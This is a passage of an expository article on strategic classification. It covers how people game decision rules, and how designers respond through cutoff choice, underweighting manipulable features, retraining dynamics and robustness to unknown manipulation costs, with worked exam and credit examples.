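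### Separable costs and a fast algorithm

Even when an accurate rule exists, the designer still has to find it. Hardt and colleagues gave a fast method for separable costs. In the simplest version, every set of features $x$ has a level $g(x)$, and changing $x$ to $y$ costs the increase in level, if there is one:

$$c(x,y)=\max\{0,\;g(y)-g(x)\}$$

The main example is spam. A message with a link to malware is worth more to a spammer than the same message without it, so a spammer who deletes the link loses that difference in value. The spammer loses nothing from changes that don't make the message less useful.

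With separable costs, anyone who games the rule heads for the accepted features with the lowest level. The designer can therefore ignore everything about a rule except the lowest level that it accepts, because two rules that agree on this let in the same people. This reduces the search to cutoffs on a single number, however many features there are. The algorithm has four steps:

1. Collect a sample of people with their natural features and true labels, and calculate each person's level.
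2. For each person, find the highest level they would pay to reach, and use it as a candidate cutoff. Add one cutoff that is too high for anyone.
3. For each candidate $s$, count the errors in the sample, given that everyone with a natural level of at least $s-v$ will get in.
4. Publish the cutoff with the fewest errors.

With enough data, this rule is almost as accurate after gaming as the best possible rule. The amount of data needed doesn't depend on how complicated the true labels are, even if they follow a pattern that would be very hard to learn without gaming. This is possible because gaming prevents even the best rule from using the complicated details. If qualified and unqualified people have much the same levels, the best rule will be poor and the algorithm will find one that is about equally poor. Perfect accuracy requires every qualified person to have a higher level than every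 unqualified person.

Sundaram and colleagues object that separable costs are rarely realistic, because they require that for any two sets of features, moving from one to the other is free in at least one direction. Suppose one student has a grade average of 85 and an SAT score of 1500, and another has 95 and 1300. Each would presumably have to work to match the other, because they are good at different things, but a separable cost implies that at least one of them could do so without effort.

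Hardt and colleagues partly address this by allowing several separable cost functions and using the lowest cost for each change a person might make. Any cost function on a finite population can be written this way, but doing so may require a great many separable functions, and the running time grows exponentially with their number.

### The review-spam test

Because this method uses only levels, it scores a review by how hard its features are to fake and gives up information about how well they predict spam. In the experiment that Hardt and colleagues ran on Brazilian reviews in 2015, word count got a tenth of the weight given to the number of links or phone numbers, since a spammer can easily pad a message but often needs to include contact details.

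The standard classifier it beat was a linear support vector machine, which fits a straight boundary with a wide margin. Earlier work had found it among the most accurate classifiers on these data. In the main comparison, the simulated spammers' cost weights differed in direction from the assumed ones by about 23 degrees, and large changes carried an extra penalty. The accuracies that Hardt and colleagues plotted all lie between 50%, which is no better than guessing, and 85%, so even the better method was wrong at least 15% of the time.

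They then built hybrids by mixing the support vector machine's weights into the assumed costs, in proportions from 0 to 100%. The hybrids were often both accurate and resistant to gaming, presumably because they took into account how predictive each feature was and how hard it was to fake. At 100%, the hybrid is just the support vector machine with a shifted boundary, so the simplest version of the method for a designer who already has a linear classifier is to shift its boundary.

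### When finding a near-optimal rule is intractable

Many plausible costs are metrics, which means that, like distances on a map, they are the same in both directions and going through a third point never reduces them. Hardt and colleagues prove that getting very close to the best possible accuracy is NP-hard for metric costs in general, even if the designer knows everyone's label and needs no sample. This strengthens the hardness result for finding the exact best rule, because accepting a near-optimal rule doesn't necessarily make the problem easy.

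The proof converts a logic puzzle into a population. The puzzle has several clauses, each offering three statements, and the task is to choose one statement from every clause so that no two choices contradict each other. The population has a group of qualified people for each pair of clauses and a group of unqualified people for each statement. Each pair of compatible statements from different clauses has a feature value that the designer can accept. Accepting it admits the qualified group for those two clauses, but also the unqualified groups for both statements.

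Hardt and colleagues choose the group sizes so that accepting any of these values is worthwhile only if the classifier accepts all the qualified groups and just one unqualified group per clause. This is possible only if the puzzle has a solution. A fast method for finding near-optimal classifiers would therefore also solve the puzzle, and this type of puzzle is a standard example of an NP-hard problem.

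The theorem rules out fast methods that always come within a certain margin of the optimal accuracy, but that margin shrinks as the population grows, so a fast method that always comes within, say, one percentage point could still exist. The theorem also doesn't establish how good the best rule is. The best rule for a population can be excellent but hard to find, or poor but easy to find, as with the narrow income band.

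Restricting the search to linear classifiers doesn't always make it tractable. Sundaram and colleagues find that the search is tractable if everyone has the same costs and every unqualified person wants acceptance more than any qualified person does, but NP-hard if preferences can take any form.

### Learning from a sample

A designer with unlimited computing power may still have only a sample of people to learn from. She typically picks a family of rules, such as all linear classifiers, and looks for the one that does best on the sample. The family is learnable if a large enough sample will almost certainly lead her to a rule nearly as good as the best in the family, whatever the population looks like.

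The standard test of whether a family of classifiers is learnable uses its VC dimension, which is the size of the largest group of people that the family can divide into accepted and rejected in every possible way. Cutoffs on a single score have a VC dimension of 1, because no cutoff can accept the lower-scoring of two people and reject the other. A family is learnable if and only if its VC dimension is finite, and the data needed grow roughly in proportion to it.

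Sundaram and colleagues adapt this test to gaming. Their strategic VC dimension counts the ways a family of rules can sort people after they respond to each rule. With $d$ features, linear classifiers have a strategic VC dimension of at most $d+1$ if everyone has the same costs, which is no higher than without gaming. But if each person can have their own cost function, the strategic VC dimension can be infinite with only two features. A good linear rule may well exist in that case, but no sample size guarantees that the designer will find it.

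The test works for gaming but not for improvement. *PAC Learning with Improvements* (2025) shows that a family with a finite strategic VC dimension may still be unlearnable when people's changes really do make them qualified. Improvement also makes some problems easier. In one example, a designer can't get the error rate below one half when people game the classifier, but can when people really improve.

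#### Limiting people's options

*Learnability Gaps of Strategic Classification* (Cohen, Mansour and colleagues, 2024) uses a manipulation graph to find out when gaming makes an easy problem unlearnable. The graph has a node for every possible set of features and an arrow from $x$ to $x'$ if a person with features $x$ can change them to $x'$. It leaves out the costs of these changes.

If nobody has more than $k$ options for changing their features, every learnable family of classifiers provably remains learnable under gaming. The data needed grow by a factor of about $\log k$, which roughly triples when $k$ rises from 10 to 1,000. If the number of options has no limit, some families that are very easy to learn without gaming become unlearnable.

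A small version of their construction shows why. Three people each have eight private options, numbered 1 to 8, and there are eight rules, one for each subset of the three people. Rule 5, for example, accepts option 5 of each person in its subset and nothing else. No two rules accept any of the same values, so without gaming the family has VC dimension 1 and is easy to learn. Once people can move to their options, each rule admits exactly the people in its subset, so the family can sort the three people in every possible way. Its strategic VC dimension is therefore 3, the base-2 logarithm of 8. With enough options, the same construction works for any number of people.

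The number of options, $k$, matters much more if the designer must learn while making real decisions. Cohen and colleagues consider people who arrive one at a time, in the worst possible order. The number of mistakes grows with $\log k$ if the designer sees each person's natural features before choosing a rule. If she sees them only afterwards, any method that doesn't use chance can make a number of mistakes that grows with $k$ itself.

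#### Features that vary continuously

A limit on the number of options doesn't help with features such as income, since anyone who can change their income by 10,000 can reach infinitely many values. Trachtenberg and Rosenfeld looked for a learnable family of rules that became unlearnable when the cost of gaming was an ordinary distance. They found none and conjectured that none existed. They did find unlearnable families that become learnable because of gaming. For example, the family of rules that accept everyone except a finite list of exact values is unlearnable without gaming. If people can move even slightly, every rule in the family accepts everybody, so there is nothing to learn.

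A year later, *Strategic PAC Learnability via Geometric Definability* (Filmus, Moran and colleagues, 2026) gave a counterexample to the conjecture, using a single feature and the same reach for everyone. Each rule's list of whom to admit is encoded in the decimals of the values it accepts. Suppose three people are at 1.333, 2.333 and 3.333, and each can move by up to a third. To admit only the first and third, a rule accepts just the values 1.101 and 3.101, where each 1 after the decimal point means "admit" and each 0 means "reject". To admit only the second, another rule accepts just 2.010. Each rule uses different decimals, so no two accept the same value, and the VC dimension is 1. But after gaming, the rules can admit any combination of the three people. Extending the construction to any number of people makes the strategic VC dimension infinite.

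Nobody would use such rules in practice, and Filmus and colleagues prove that more natural families stay learnable if fixed formulas describe both the rules and people's reach, using only arithmetic, exponentials, logarithms and comparisons. This condition covers linear classifiers, decision trees and the usual kinds of neural networks, with most common measures of distance. At high accuracy, the amount of data needed depends mainly on how many adjustable numbers the rules have. But the most general version of the theorem contains a constant of unknown size, so a designer can't use it to calculate how many people to sample.

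The formula can give different people different reach. In one example, a linear classifier uses two features, and the second also measures a person's resources and determines how far they can move. The family of such classifiers is still learnable. Sundaram and colleagues found that person-specific costs can make linear classifiers unlearnable, but their result lets costs vary arbitrarily from person to person, while here one formula gives everyone's reach.

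## Unequal ability to game, and why to use data less

If all applicants can add the same number of points to their scores by gaming, and the school knows that number, it can cancel out the gaming by raising its cutoff by that amount. This doesn't work if some applicants can add more points than others and the school can't tell which ones.

Suppose that half the applicants at every natural score still pay 0.1 a point for exam tricks, while the other half have found a crammer who charges 0.05. Their reaches are 10 and 20. As before, people with a natural score of 60 or more are qualified. Under a cutoff $c$ between 70 and 80:

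- Applicants with a reach of 10 get in if their natural score is at least $c-10$. The school wrongly rejects those between 60 and $c-10$, who make up $c-70$ percent of this group.
- Applicants with a reach of 20 get in if their natural score is at least $c-20$. The school wrongly accepts those between $c-20$ and 60, who make up $80-c$ percent of this group.

Each group is half the population, so the percentage of wrong decisions is

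$$\tfrac12(c-70)+\tfrac12(80-c)=5$$

Every cutoff from 70 to 80 gets 5% of decisions wrong, and cutoffs outside that range do worse. Moving the cutoff within the range only changes who is misjudged. At 70, all the errors come from admitting unqualified people with the cheap crammer, while at 80 they all come from rejecting qualified people with the expensive one.

No other rule does better unless it decides partly at random. A qualified applicant with a natural score of 62 and a reach of 10 can get no higher than 72, and neither can an unqualified applicant with a natural score of 52 and a reach of 20. The unqualified applicant can show any score that the qualified one can, so any rule that admits the qualified applicant also admits the unqualified one. The same is true of every such pair in which the qualified applicant's natural score is between 60 and 70, so every non-random rule has an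 error rate of at least 5%.

These errors come from differences in reach that the school can't observe, not from the amount of gaming. If everyone had a reach of 20, a cutoff of 80 would produce no errors, even though 20% of the population would game the exam, compared with 15% here. If the school knew who used which crammer, it could also avoid all errors by setting a cutoff of 70 for one group and 80 for the other.

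A lottery can be as accurate as the best cutoff without anyone paying for tricks. If the chance of acceptance rises steadily from 0 at a score of 50 to 1 at 70, each extra point adds only 0.05 to it, so nobody gains by buying points, even from the cheap crammer. This rule gets 5% of decisions wrong, the same share as the best cutoff.

### The case for a smaller weight

In *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, Frankel and Kartik (2021) study decisions that vary by degree, such as the size of a scholarship. Each applicant has a natural score $x$ and a gaming ability $g$, but the school sees only the score $y$ that the applicant shows. It awards $d=\beta y+\beta_0$, where the weight $\beta$ is how much the award rises per point. The school wants the award to match $x$, and its loss is the average of $(d-x)^2$.

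Gaming gets more expensive the further a person goes. Showing $y$ instead of $x$ costs $(y-x)^2/(2mg)$, where $m$ measures how easy the score is to manipulate in general. An extra point brings $\beta$ and costs $(y-x)/(mg)$, so people add points until the two are equal:

$$y = x + m\beta g$$

If everyone has the same gaming ability, everyone adds the same number of points. The school can then work out each person's natural score exactly, whatever weight it uses, and a weight of 1 with the right constant $\beta_0$ makes every award correct. If gaming ability varies, a score of 75 might come from a natural score of 70 with a little gaming or a natural score of 60 with a lot. A larger weight makes these cases harder to tell apart because it widens the gap between what good and bad gamers add.

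Frankel and Kartik split the school's loss into two parts. Information loss is the error that remains when the school makes the best linear estimate of $x$ from the scores people show. Misallocation loss is the extra error from awarding something other than that estimate. At a fixed point, retraining has made the award equal to the estimate, so only information loss remains.

In their main example, $m$ is 1, and natural scores and gaming ability are uncorrelated and each have a variance of 1. Measured from the averages, the award then misses the natural score by $\beta^2 g-(1-\beta)x$, so the loss is

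$$L(\beta)=(1-\beta)^2+\beta^4$$

The term $(1-\beta)^2$ arises because the award reflects only a fraction $\beta$ of the natural differences between people. The term $\beta^4$ comes from gaming, and it grows quickly because a larger weight both leads people to game more and turns each extra point into a larger award.

The table shows the loss at four weights, assuming that the school always sets the constant so that awards are right on average.

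| Weight | Information loss | Misallocation loss | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ignore the score) | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.59 (best weight) | 0.258 | 0.031 | 0.289 |
| 0.68 (fixed point) | 0.318 | 0 | 0.318 |
| 1 (naive weight) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

The naive weight of 1 would be perfect if nobody gamed the exam, but once people do, it is as bad as ignoring the score. Moving to the fixed point removes about two-thirds of that loss, and committing to 0.59 removes 9% of what is left. At 0.59 the school deliberately underuses its data, because a regression on the resulting scores would give a weight of 0.74.

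The best weight is below the fixed point of 0.68. If the school cuts the weight slightly from there, information loss falls steadily because people game less, while misallocation loss barely rises because it is at its minimum at the fixed point. A cut of 0.01 lowers information loss by 0.0064 and raises misallocation loss by only 0.0004. A cut of 0.1 lowers information loss by about ten times as much (0.064) but raises misallocation loss by more than ninety times as much (0.036), so further cuts eventually stop being worthwhile.

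This argument proves that a small cut helps. Frankel and Kartik also prove that the best weight overall is below every positive fixed point, even when there are several. If natural scores and gaming ability are uncorrelated, the best weight is at least about 79% of the fixed point, however easy the score is to manipulate. The theory therefore supports only a moderate discount on manipulable data in this case.

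The benefit of commitment can be much larger if people with low natural scores are the best at gaming. Frankel and Kartik suggest that online sellers might be like this, since those who buy fake reviews may also cut corners on quality. In an extreme case, where natural scores and gaming ability are almost perfectly negatively correlated and manipulability is at a particular level, the fixed point is nearly as bad as ignoring the data, while the best weight is nearly perfect.

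### When gaming ability is worth knowing about

The two-group exam assumed that qualified and unqualified people were equally likely to have the cheap crammer. If only qualified people have him, any cutoff from 70 to 80 makes no mistakes, because qualified people can reach it and unqualified people can't. If only unqualified people have him, the same cutoffs get 10% of decisions wrong. In these versions the population is no longer split evenly between the two reaches, but the results differ mainly because reach is now correlated with being qualified.

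Michael Spence's 1973 model of the job market describes the favourable case. More able people can acquire an impressive credential more easily, so the credential can reveal who is more able. Frankel and Kartik point out that under conditions like these, a fixed point can already match every decision to the person's true quality, so commitment cannot improve on it.

A designer may also value gaming ability for its own sake. A student who is good at preparing for an admissions test may be good at preparing for later exams too. Frankel and Kartik model this by having the designer match a blend of natural score and gaming ability, with a share $\kappa$ for gaming ability. A larger weight on the test makes scores reveal more about gaming ability and less about the natural score. When the two are uncorrelated, the best weight is below the fixed point only if

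$$\kappa < 1-\frac{\sqrt{1+4m}-1}{2m}$$

With $m=1$ the threshold is about 0.38. Above it, the designer should give the test more weight than a regression would. The advice to use data less can also reverse if a higher score is valuable in itself, as when an employer wants the output being measured. But a government that cares about the effort people waste on gaming has another reason to reduce the test's weight.

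### Several features and a single score

Most classifiers use more than one feature, and some features are easier to game than others. *Scoring Strategic Agents* (Ball, 2019) extends the model to this case by giving each person a separate gaming ability for each feature. If everyone has the same abilities, gaming again does no harm, because the designer can predict everyone's changes and subtract them. When abilities differ between people, the designer gives less weight to features that are less accurate or that people vary more in their ability to game.

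Standard methods of shrinking weights don't make this adjustment. LASSO, a popular one, penalises large weights to keep a model from fitting noise, and drops the features that predict least. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025), in *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, simulated a case with two features in which the better predictor was also much easier to manipulate. As the penalty grew, LASSO first dropped the feature that was harder to manipulate. Their method, which accounts for how hard each feature is to manipulate, shifted weight towards the harder one as gaming became easier.

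Ball also considers a decision maker who can't commit to a rule in advance. A bank that sees an applicant's features will use them however is best at that moment. But many banks see only a credit score from a company such as FICO, which combines the features by a fixed formula. The company can give a manipulable feature less weight than the bank would like, and the bank can't correct this because it doesn't know which feature produced the score. To keep the bank willing to use the score without adjusting it, the company has to give some other feature more weight than the bank would.

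Ball's main example has two features that are equally good measures of quality. Suppose one is the length of a person's credit history and the other is how little of their available credit they use, which people can game by spreading purchases over several cards. The standard deviation of gaming ability is 1 for history and 2 for credit use. Quality has a variance of 1, and decisions are again right on average. Ball's equations give the weights below, where the error is the average squared gap between the decision and the person's quality.

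| How the bank decides | Weight on history | Weight on credit use | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores gaming | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.395 |
| Sees both features, can't commit | 0.338 | 0.285 | 0.377 |
| Sees only the score | 0.350 | 0.273 | 0.376 |
| Commits to a rule | 0.332 | 0.262 | 0.375 |

A bank that could see the features behind the score would prefer weights of 0.335 and 0.289. Ball proves that a well-designed score beats full disclosure in almost every case with several features, but the improvement here is tiny. Without gaming the error would be 0.333, so even full commitment recovers very little of the accuracy lost to gaming. With only one feature, a linear score doesn't help, because the bank can work out the feature from it.

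Both theories consider only linear rules. Ball shows that when gaming ability varies enough, some nonlinear rules are more accurate than the best linear one, although he considers the rules he constructs unrealistic.

### Retraining as a substitute for foresight

Many organisations respond to gaming by retraining on recent data. This requires no knowledge of manipulation costs, and it works fairly well in Frankel and Kartik's example. If the current weight is $\beta$, a regression on the scores people show gives a new weight of $1/(1+\beta^2)$. Starting from the naive weight of 1, retraining gives weights of 0.5, 0.8, 0.61, 0.73 and 0.65, and settles at 0.68. The third retraining happens to land close to the best weight, with a loss of 0.291. Further retraining makes the rule worse, with the loss settling at 0.318.

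If the score is three times as easy to manipulate, so that $m=3$, retraining never settles. A high weight causes so much gaming that the next regression gives the score very little weight. People then stop gaming, the score looks reliable again, and the weight goes back up. The weight ends up alternating between about 0.87 and 0.13, with losses of 5.2 and 0.76. Ignoring the score would give a loss of 1, and the best weight, one third, gives 0.56.

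Slower updating can stop such a cycle. If the designer moves only halfway to the new weight each time, the weight settles at the fixed point of 0.40, where the loss is 0.60. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) describes earlier work that found a similar benefit from updating models and letting people respond on separate timescales. Slower updating makes retraining more stable but doesn't change which fixed points exist.

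#### When retraining converges

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives general conditions for convergence. Its framework covers any model that changes its own data, whether through gaming or in some other way. The paper calls a fixed point "performatively stable" and the best rule to commit to "performatively optimal".

They prove that retraining converges to a single fixed point if a small change in the rule has a small enough effect on the data, and if the loss function is smooth and curves upwards everywhere. Each round then multiplies the remaining distance to the fixed point by at most

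$$\varepsilon\,\frac{L}{\mu}$$

Retraining converges if $\varepsilon L/\mu$ is below 1, where $\varepsilon$ limits how far the data can move per unit of change in the rule, $L$ limits how quickly the slope of the loss function changes, and $\mu$ is the function's minimum upward curvature. Perdomo and colleagues show that retraining can fail to converge if any one of the conditions on data movement, slope or curvature is missing.

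In the simplest case where retraining fails, a forecaster predicts a number between 0 and 1. If the prediction is below one half, the outcome is 1; otherwise it is 0. Something like this could happen with traffic, if a forecast of empty roads brought out enough drivers to fill them. A forecaster who retrains on the latest outcome alone alternates between 0 and 1 and is completely wrong every time. The best prediction is one half, which has a squared error of a quarter, but a forecaster who started there would move away from it at the next retraining.

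Perdomo and colleagues prove that fixed points are close to the best rule when the data respond only weakly to the rule and the loss function isn't too sensitive to changes in the data. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) describes a case where a stronger response still lets retraining converge, but to the rule with the highest loss.

#### Retraining the exam cutoff

These convergence results don't cover the exam, because a count of wrong decisions jumps instead of changing smoothly. Suppose everyone again has a reach of 10 and the school starts with the naive cutoff of 60. The people who show exactly 60 are unqualified, so when the school retrains, it raises the cutoff to just above 60 to reject them. Next time, nearly everyone at the new cutoff is unqualified, so the school raises it slightly again.

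The cutoff rises in this way until it reaches 65. Half the people who show exactly 65 are qualified, so the school no longer gains by rejecting them. Every cutoff from 65 to 70 is a fixed point, and retraining stops at the worst of them, with 5% of decisions wrong. With the two crammers, the cutoff stops at 67.5 and the school gets 7.5% of decisions wrong, when it could get only 5% wrong.

Retraining can also go wrong if the school learns only about the people it admits. Suppose it starts with a cutoff of 75 when everyone has a reach of 10. It rejects qualified people with natural scores between 60 and 65, but everyone it admits is qualified, so it sees no reason to change. Lenders have the same problem, since they never find out whether a rejected applicant would have repaid. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) shows that retraining only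 on observed outcomes can undermine the guarantee that the process converges to a fixed point. The paper proposes optimising for the worst case within a plausible range for the missing outcomes, which keeps the result within a bounded distance of the true fixed point.

#### A simulation where retraining fails badly

Björkegren and colleagues simulated 10,000 people with three features. The best predictor by far was also the easiest feature to manipulate. Manipulation was ten times as easy for a random half of the people as for the rest. The designer knew how the difficulty varied across the population but not how difficult manipulation was for each person. The table shows each rule's average squared error on the data used to fit it and after people had responded to it.

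| Rule | Weight on the best predictor | Error on training data | Error in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary regression | 3.01 | 0.25 | 4,198 |
| Retrained once | −0.02 | 1.90 | 1,491 |
| Retrained twice | 3.01 | 0.25 | 4,215 |
| Retrained 1,000 times | 3.54 | 0.32 | 8,401 |
| Retrained 1,001 times | 0.30 | 1.57 | 1,101 |
| Strategy-robust | 0.29 | 7.27 | 6.86 |

The very large errors follow from the formula for gaming. With a weight of about 3, someone who finds manipulation easy raises the best predictor by about 30 units, which raises their decision by about 90. Retraining then moves the weight to the other features, which people also manipulate. Each retrained rule fits its own training data very well, so a designer who checks only those data would expect it to work.

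Björkegren and colleagues chose the parameters to show a case where manipulation has a large effect, and the simulated people behaved exactly as the strategy-robust method assumed. Comparing the retrained rules' errors with the strategy-robust rule's 6.86 also makes that method look better than it is. The published parameters imply that giving everyone the same decision, which requires no data, would produce an error of about 10. The strategy-robust rule's error is roughly a third lower than that, while the retrained rules' errors are more than a hundred times higher.

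In simulations based on phone data from their field experiment in Kenya, retraining did much better. After about four rounds it performed almost as well as the strategy-robust method, but then it got worse. The decline was small for predicting income, but the rule for predicting intelligence eventually did worse than it had before any retraining. These results are weaker evidence against retraining than the first simulation, but they are probably more relevant to ordinary applications.

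### Competitors and the temptation to use all the data

A designer who can work out the best weight may still be unable to stick to it. In Frankel and Kartik's example, if every lender uses a weight of 0.59, each has a loss of 0.289. A lender too small to affect how borrowers behave could switch to 0.74, the weight given by a regression on the current data. Borrowers would go on gaming as if the weight were 0.59, and this lender's loss would fall to 0.258. But if every lender reasons this way, the market ends up at the fixed point, where each has a loss of 0.318.

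Frankel and Kartik therefore suggest that a fixed point may be a good prediction of what happens in a competitive market. In their example, a single college has little influence on how much students prepare for a national test, so it has little reason to underuse the scores. More competition between colleges could make admissions less accurate. Their advice applies more directly to a company like Google, whose search algorithm strongly affects how website owners behave.

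Even a monopolist faces a similar temptation. If it raises the weight from 0.59 to 0.74, its loss falls to 0.258 at first, but rises to 0.37 once people adjust. To keep the lower weight, it has to be patient enough to ignore an apparent improvement in the current data.

Frankel and Kartik mention government intervention as a possible remedy when designers compete. Ball's credit score is another, because a bank that never sees the features can't put more weight on them. But the scoring company must itself keep to its formula. Ball models only one such company and leaves open whether several competing ones could sustain any of the benefit.

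## Why manipulation costs are hard to measure

In the exam example, the school only needed to know how many points people would buy. The designer of a classifier with several features needs much more information about gaming, and the standard model assumes that they have it. Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld (2024), in *One-Shot Strategic Classification Under Unknown Costs*, object that this assumption "effectively takes the sting out of Goodhart's law", since a designer who can predict people's responses can often cancel them out in advance.

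### What the designer would have to know

Suppose a school adds up two exam scores, in maths and English, and acceptance is worth 1. A pupil who adds $a$ points in maths and $b$ points in English pays

$$0.1\sqrt{a^2+b^2+2\rho ab}$$

The number $\rho$ describes how the two changes interact. It is negative if tricks learned for one exam also help with the other, and positive if preparing for both at once is especially tiring. Raising a single score by 10 points costs 1 whatever $\rho$ is. But the most a pupil will add to the total is 20 points if $\rho$ is −0.5, 14.1 points if it is 0, and 11.5 points if it is 0.5. A school that perfectly measured the cost of raising each score but assumed that $\rho$ was 0 could set its cutoff almost 6 points too low if $\rho$ was really −0.5.

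With $d$ features, this kind of cost function contains one cost for each feature and one interaction for each pair, which makes $d(d+1)/2$ numbers. That is 3 numbers for two features, 55 for ten and 5,050 for a hundred. If the matrix $\Sigma$ holds these numbers and acceptance is worth $v$, Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld's results imply that the most anyone will add to a weighted total $w\cdot x$ is

$$v\sqrt{w^\top\Sigma^{-1}w}$$

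Because the formula uses the inverse of the cost matrix, errors in the lowest costs matter most. Suppose a unit of one feature costs 1 and a unit of another costs 0.1, with equal weights and no interaction. People can then raise the total by about 10. If the second feature really costs 0.05, they can raise the total by 20. An error of 0.05 in the cost of the first feature would change the answer by less than 0.01.

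Some manipulation costs can be estimated from prices, but prices are an incomplete measure. *Robust Strategic Classification under Decision-Dependent Cost Uncertainty* (Alhanouti, Bayraksan and Naghizadeh, 2026) assumes that college applicants find it twice as costly to add extracurricular activities as to raise an SAT score. It cites the prices of test-prep courses and figures on family spending on youth sports. The price of a course doesn't show how many points it adds, and it leaves out effort, the risk of getting caught and any reluctance to cheat.

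The designer can also try to infer costs from behaviour, but she sees only the features that people choose to show. Podimata points out that even a designer who knows the cost function can't work out a person's natural features from the ones they show. Data from the whole population is more informative. On the exam, the width of the gap in scores below the cutoff shows how far people would raise their scores to pass, but only if they respond exactly as the model assumes.

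Several methods estimate manipulation costs by deploying one rule after another and watching how people respond. Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld argue that many institutions can't do this. Repeated changes may be too costly in financial regulation, experimenting on pupils may be unethical, and deploying a bad rule even once could do serious harm in environmental conservation. Measuring how costs differ between people is even harder and usually takes an experiment like the one Björkegren and colleagues ran in Kenya.

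Finally, people respond to the rule as they understand it, which may differ from the rule as published, so the designer needs to know what they believe. *The Double-Edged Sword of Behavioral Responses in Strategic Classification* (Ebrahimi, Vaccaro and Naghizadeh, 2024) reports a study of how well people use information about a classifier's weights. Participants tended to underrate the most important feature and overrate the least important one. The bias grew when the classifier had more features or more unequal weights.

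### How a small error can ruin a rule

Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld prove that a designer who has only one chance to choose a rule can choose a very bad one even with a good guess at the costs. In a version of their example adapted to the exam, 90% of applicants are unqualified and have a natural score of 59, while the other 10% are qualified and have a natural score of 61. The school doesn't know whether everyone's reach is 10 or 14.

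| Cutoff | Wrong decisions if reach is 10 | Wrong decisions if reach is 14 |
|---|---|---|
| 70 | 0% | 90% |
| 72 | 10% | 90% |
| 74 | 10% | 0% |

A cutoff of 70 is perfect if reach is 10, but if reach is 14, every unqualified applicant can get in. A cutoff of 74 is perfect if reach is 14, but if reach is 10, no qualified applicant can get in. A cutoff of 72, halfway between them, is the worst choice because it is wrong for one of the two groups in either case.

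Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld's general proof works in the same way for any number of features. For any two different cost matrices, however similar, there is a direction in which people can move further under one than under the other. The proof puts the qualified and unqualified people on two parallel planes across that direction, closer together than the difference in reach. People are spread out along both planes, so tilting the boundary would misclassify some of them. The designer can only shift it, and no shift classifies everyone correctly under both matrices. If a share $\epsilon$ of people are qualified, a rule that is perfect under one matrix has an error rate of $\epsilon$ or $1-\epsilon$ under the other, which is 50% when the groups are equal in size.

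This population is a worst case, and it has to become more extreme as the designer's mistake gets smaller. If the school is wrong about reach by only 0.1 points, the two groups have to be within 0.1 points of each other for its rule to fail like this. When natural scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100, the same mistake leads the school to misclassify only 0.1% of applicants.

Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld also analyse two groups with bell-shaped distributions, which are closer to ordinary data. Suppose the groups are the same size, qualified people average 70 on the exam, unqualified people average 50, and the standard deviation in each group is 5. With the right correction for gaming, 2.3% of decisions are wrong. According to their formula, the error rate rises to 2.5% if the correction is off by 1 point, 8% if it is off by 5, and 25% if it is off by 10.

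A small error in the correction does little damage here, but a small error in the estimated manipulation costs can produce a large error in the correction, particularly when some features have very low costs. Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld plot cases with up to about a thousand features, some with far lower costs than others, and the added error rises towards 50% as the number of features grows.

Deliberately overestimating how much people can change their features can put the cutoff beyond what qualified people can reach, though it would be a natural precaution against an attacker.

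### Planning for a range of costs

Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld propose a minimax rule, which makes the worst case as good as possible. The designer doesn't have to name a single cost function. She gives a lowest and highest plausible cost for each feature, and the algorithm then repeats two steps:

1. For the current rule, find the costs in the plausible range that would do the most damage. These costs matter only through the largest amount that people could add to their weighted total, so the search is over a single number.
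2. Adjust the weights to reduce the damage under those costs.

To make the search manageable, the algorithm replaces the number of errors with a penalty that also counts near misses. It minimises this plus a second penalty on weights that people could easily exploit. Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld prove that the algorithm comes close to the lowest possible worst-case penalty, and the resulting bound on errors still holds if manipulation costs later change within the range.

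Choosing a cutoff to minimize the worst-case error reduces accuracy in the likely cases. If natural scores are spread evenly and the school knows only that reach is between 10 and 14, the minimax cutoff is 72. It gets at most 2% of decisions wrong, whereas a cutoff of 70 could get 4% wrong. But if reach is in fact 10, a school that trusted its best guess and set the cutoff at 70 would make no errors. If reach could be anywhere from 0 to 20, even the minimax cutoff could get 10% of decisions wrong, the same error rate as ignoring gaming when reach was 10.

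In the population with scores of 59 and 61, the minimax cutoff is 74. This reduces the worst case from 90% to 10%, but rejecting everyone would do the same. Minimax design protects against a bad guess about the cost, but it doesn't reveal the true cost. It also offers no guarantee if the true cost lies outside the assumed range, so a designer has a reason to choose a wide one. Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld's work is theoretical, and they still assume that people respond rationally to the true rule.

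### Costs that depend on the rule

Even an accurate estimate can go out of date, because using a classifier can change manipulation costs. When many American colleges made tests optional during the pandemic, demand for test preparation fell, and families spent more on essay coaching and extracurricular activities. Alhanouti and colleagues therefore argue that a college should consider how this year's rule will affect next year's manipulation costs.

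In the model, a college knows the current costs when it chooses its first rule. The weights in that rule determine a range of possible costs for next year's applicants, but not the exact values. The college chooses the rule that minimises its loss this year plus its worst-case loss next year, knowing it can then see the new costs and choose a new rule.

They simulated 10,000 applicants using published data on SAT scores and extracurricular activities, and compared this method with one that ignored the effect on future costs. The table shows averages per 100 applicants in each year.

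| | Ignores effect on costs | Anticipates it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong decisions, first year | 25.9 | 26.8 |
| Wrong decisions, second year | 23.7 | 7.4 |
| Unqualified applicants who manipulate, both years added | 41.1 | 15.7 |
| Qualified applicants who manipulate, both years added | 11.0 | 23.7 |

The college that looks ahead makes slightly more mistakes in the first year and far fewer in the second, because its first rule keeps manipulation costs high. Qualified applicants bear part of the burden of this improvement, since more than twice as many of them manipulate their features, nearly all in the first year.

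The experiment shows how much foresight could help if costs behave as the model assumes, but it doesn't test that assumption, because Alhanouti and colleagues chose the numbers linking weights to future costs. Even the direction of the effect is uncertain. In their account of test-optional admissions, putting less weight on a test makes preparation cheaper because fewer people want it, whereas in their simulation, putting more weight on a feature allows its manipulation cost to fall. Both could happen in practice, because high demand raises tutors' prices at first but also attracts more tutors. To use the method, a designer would have to know which effect was stronger.

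### How language models changed the cost of a cover letter

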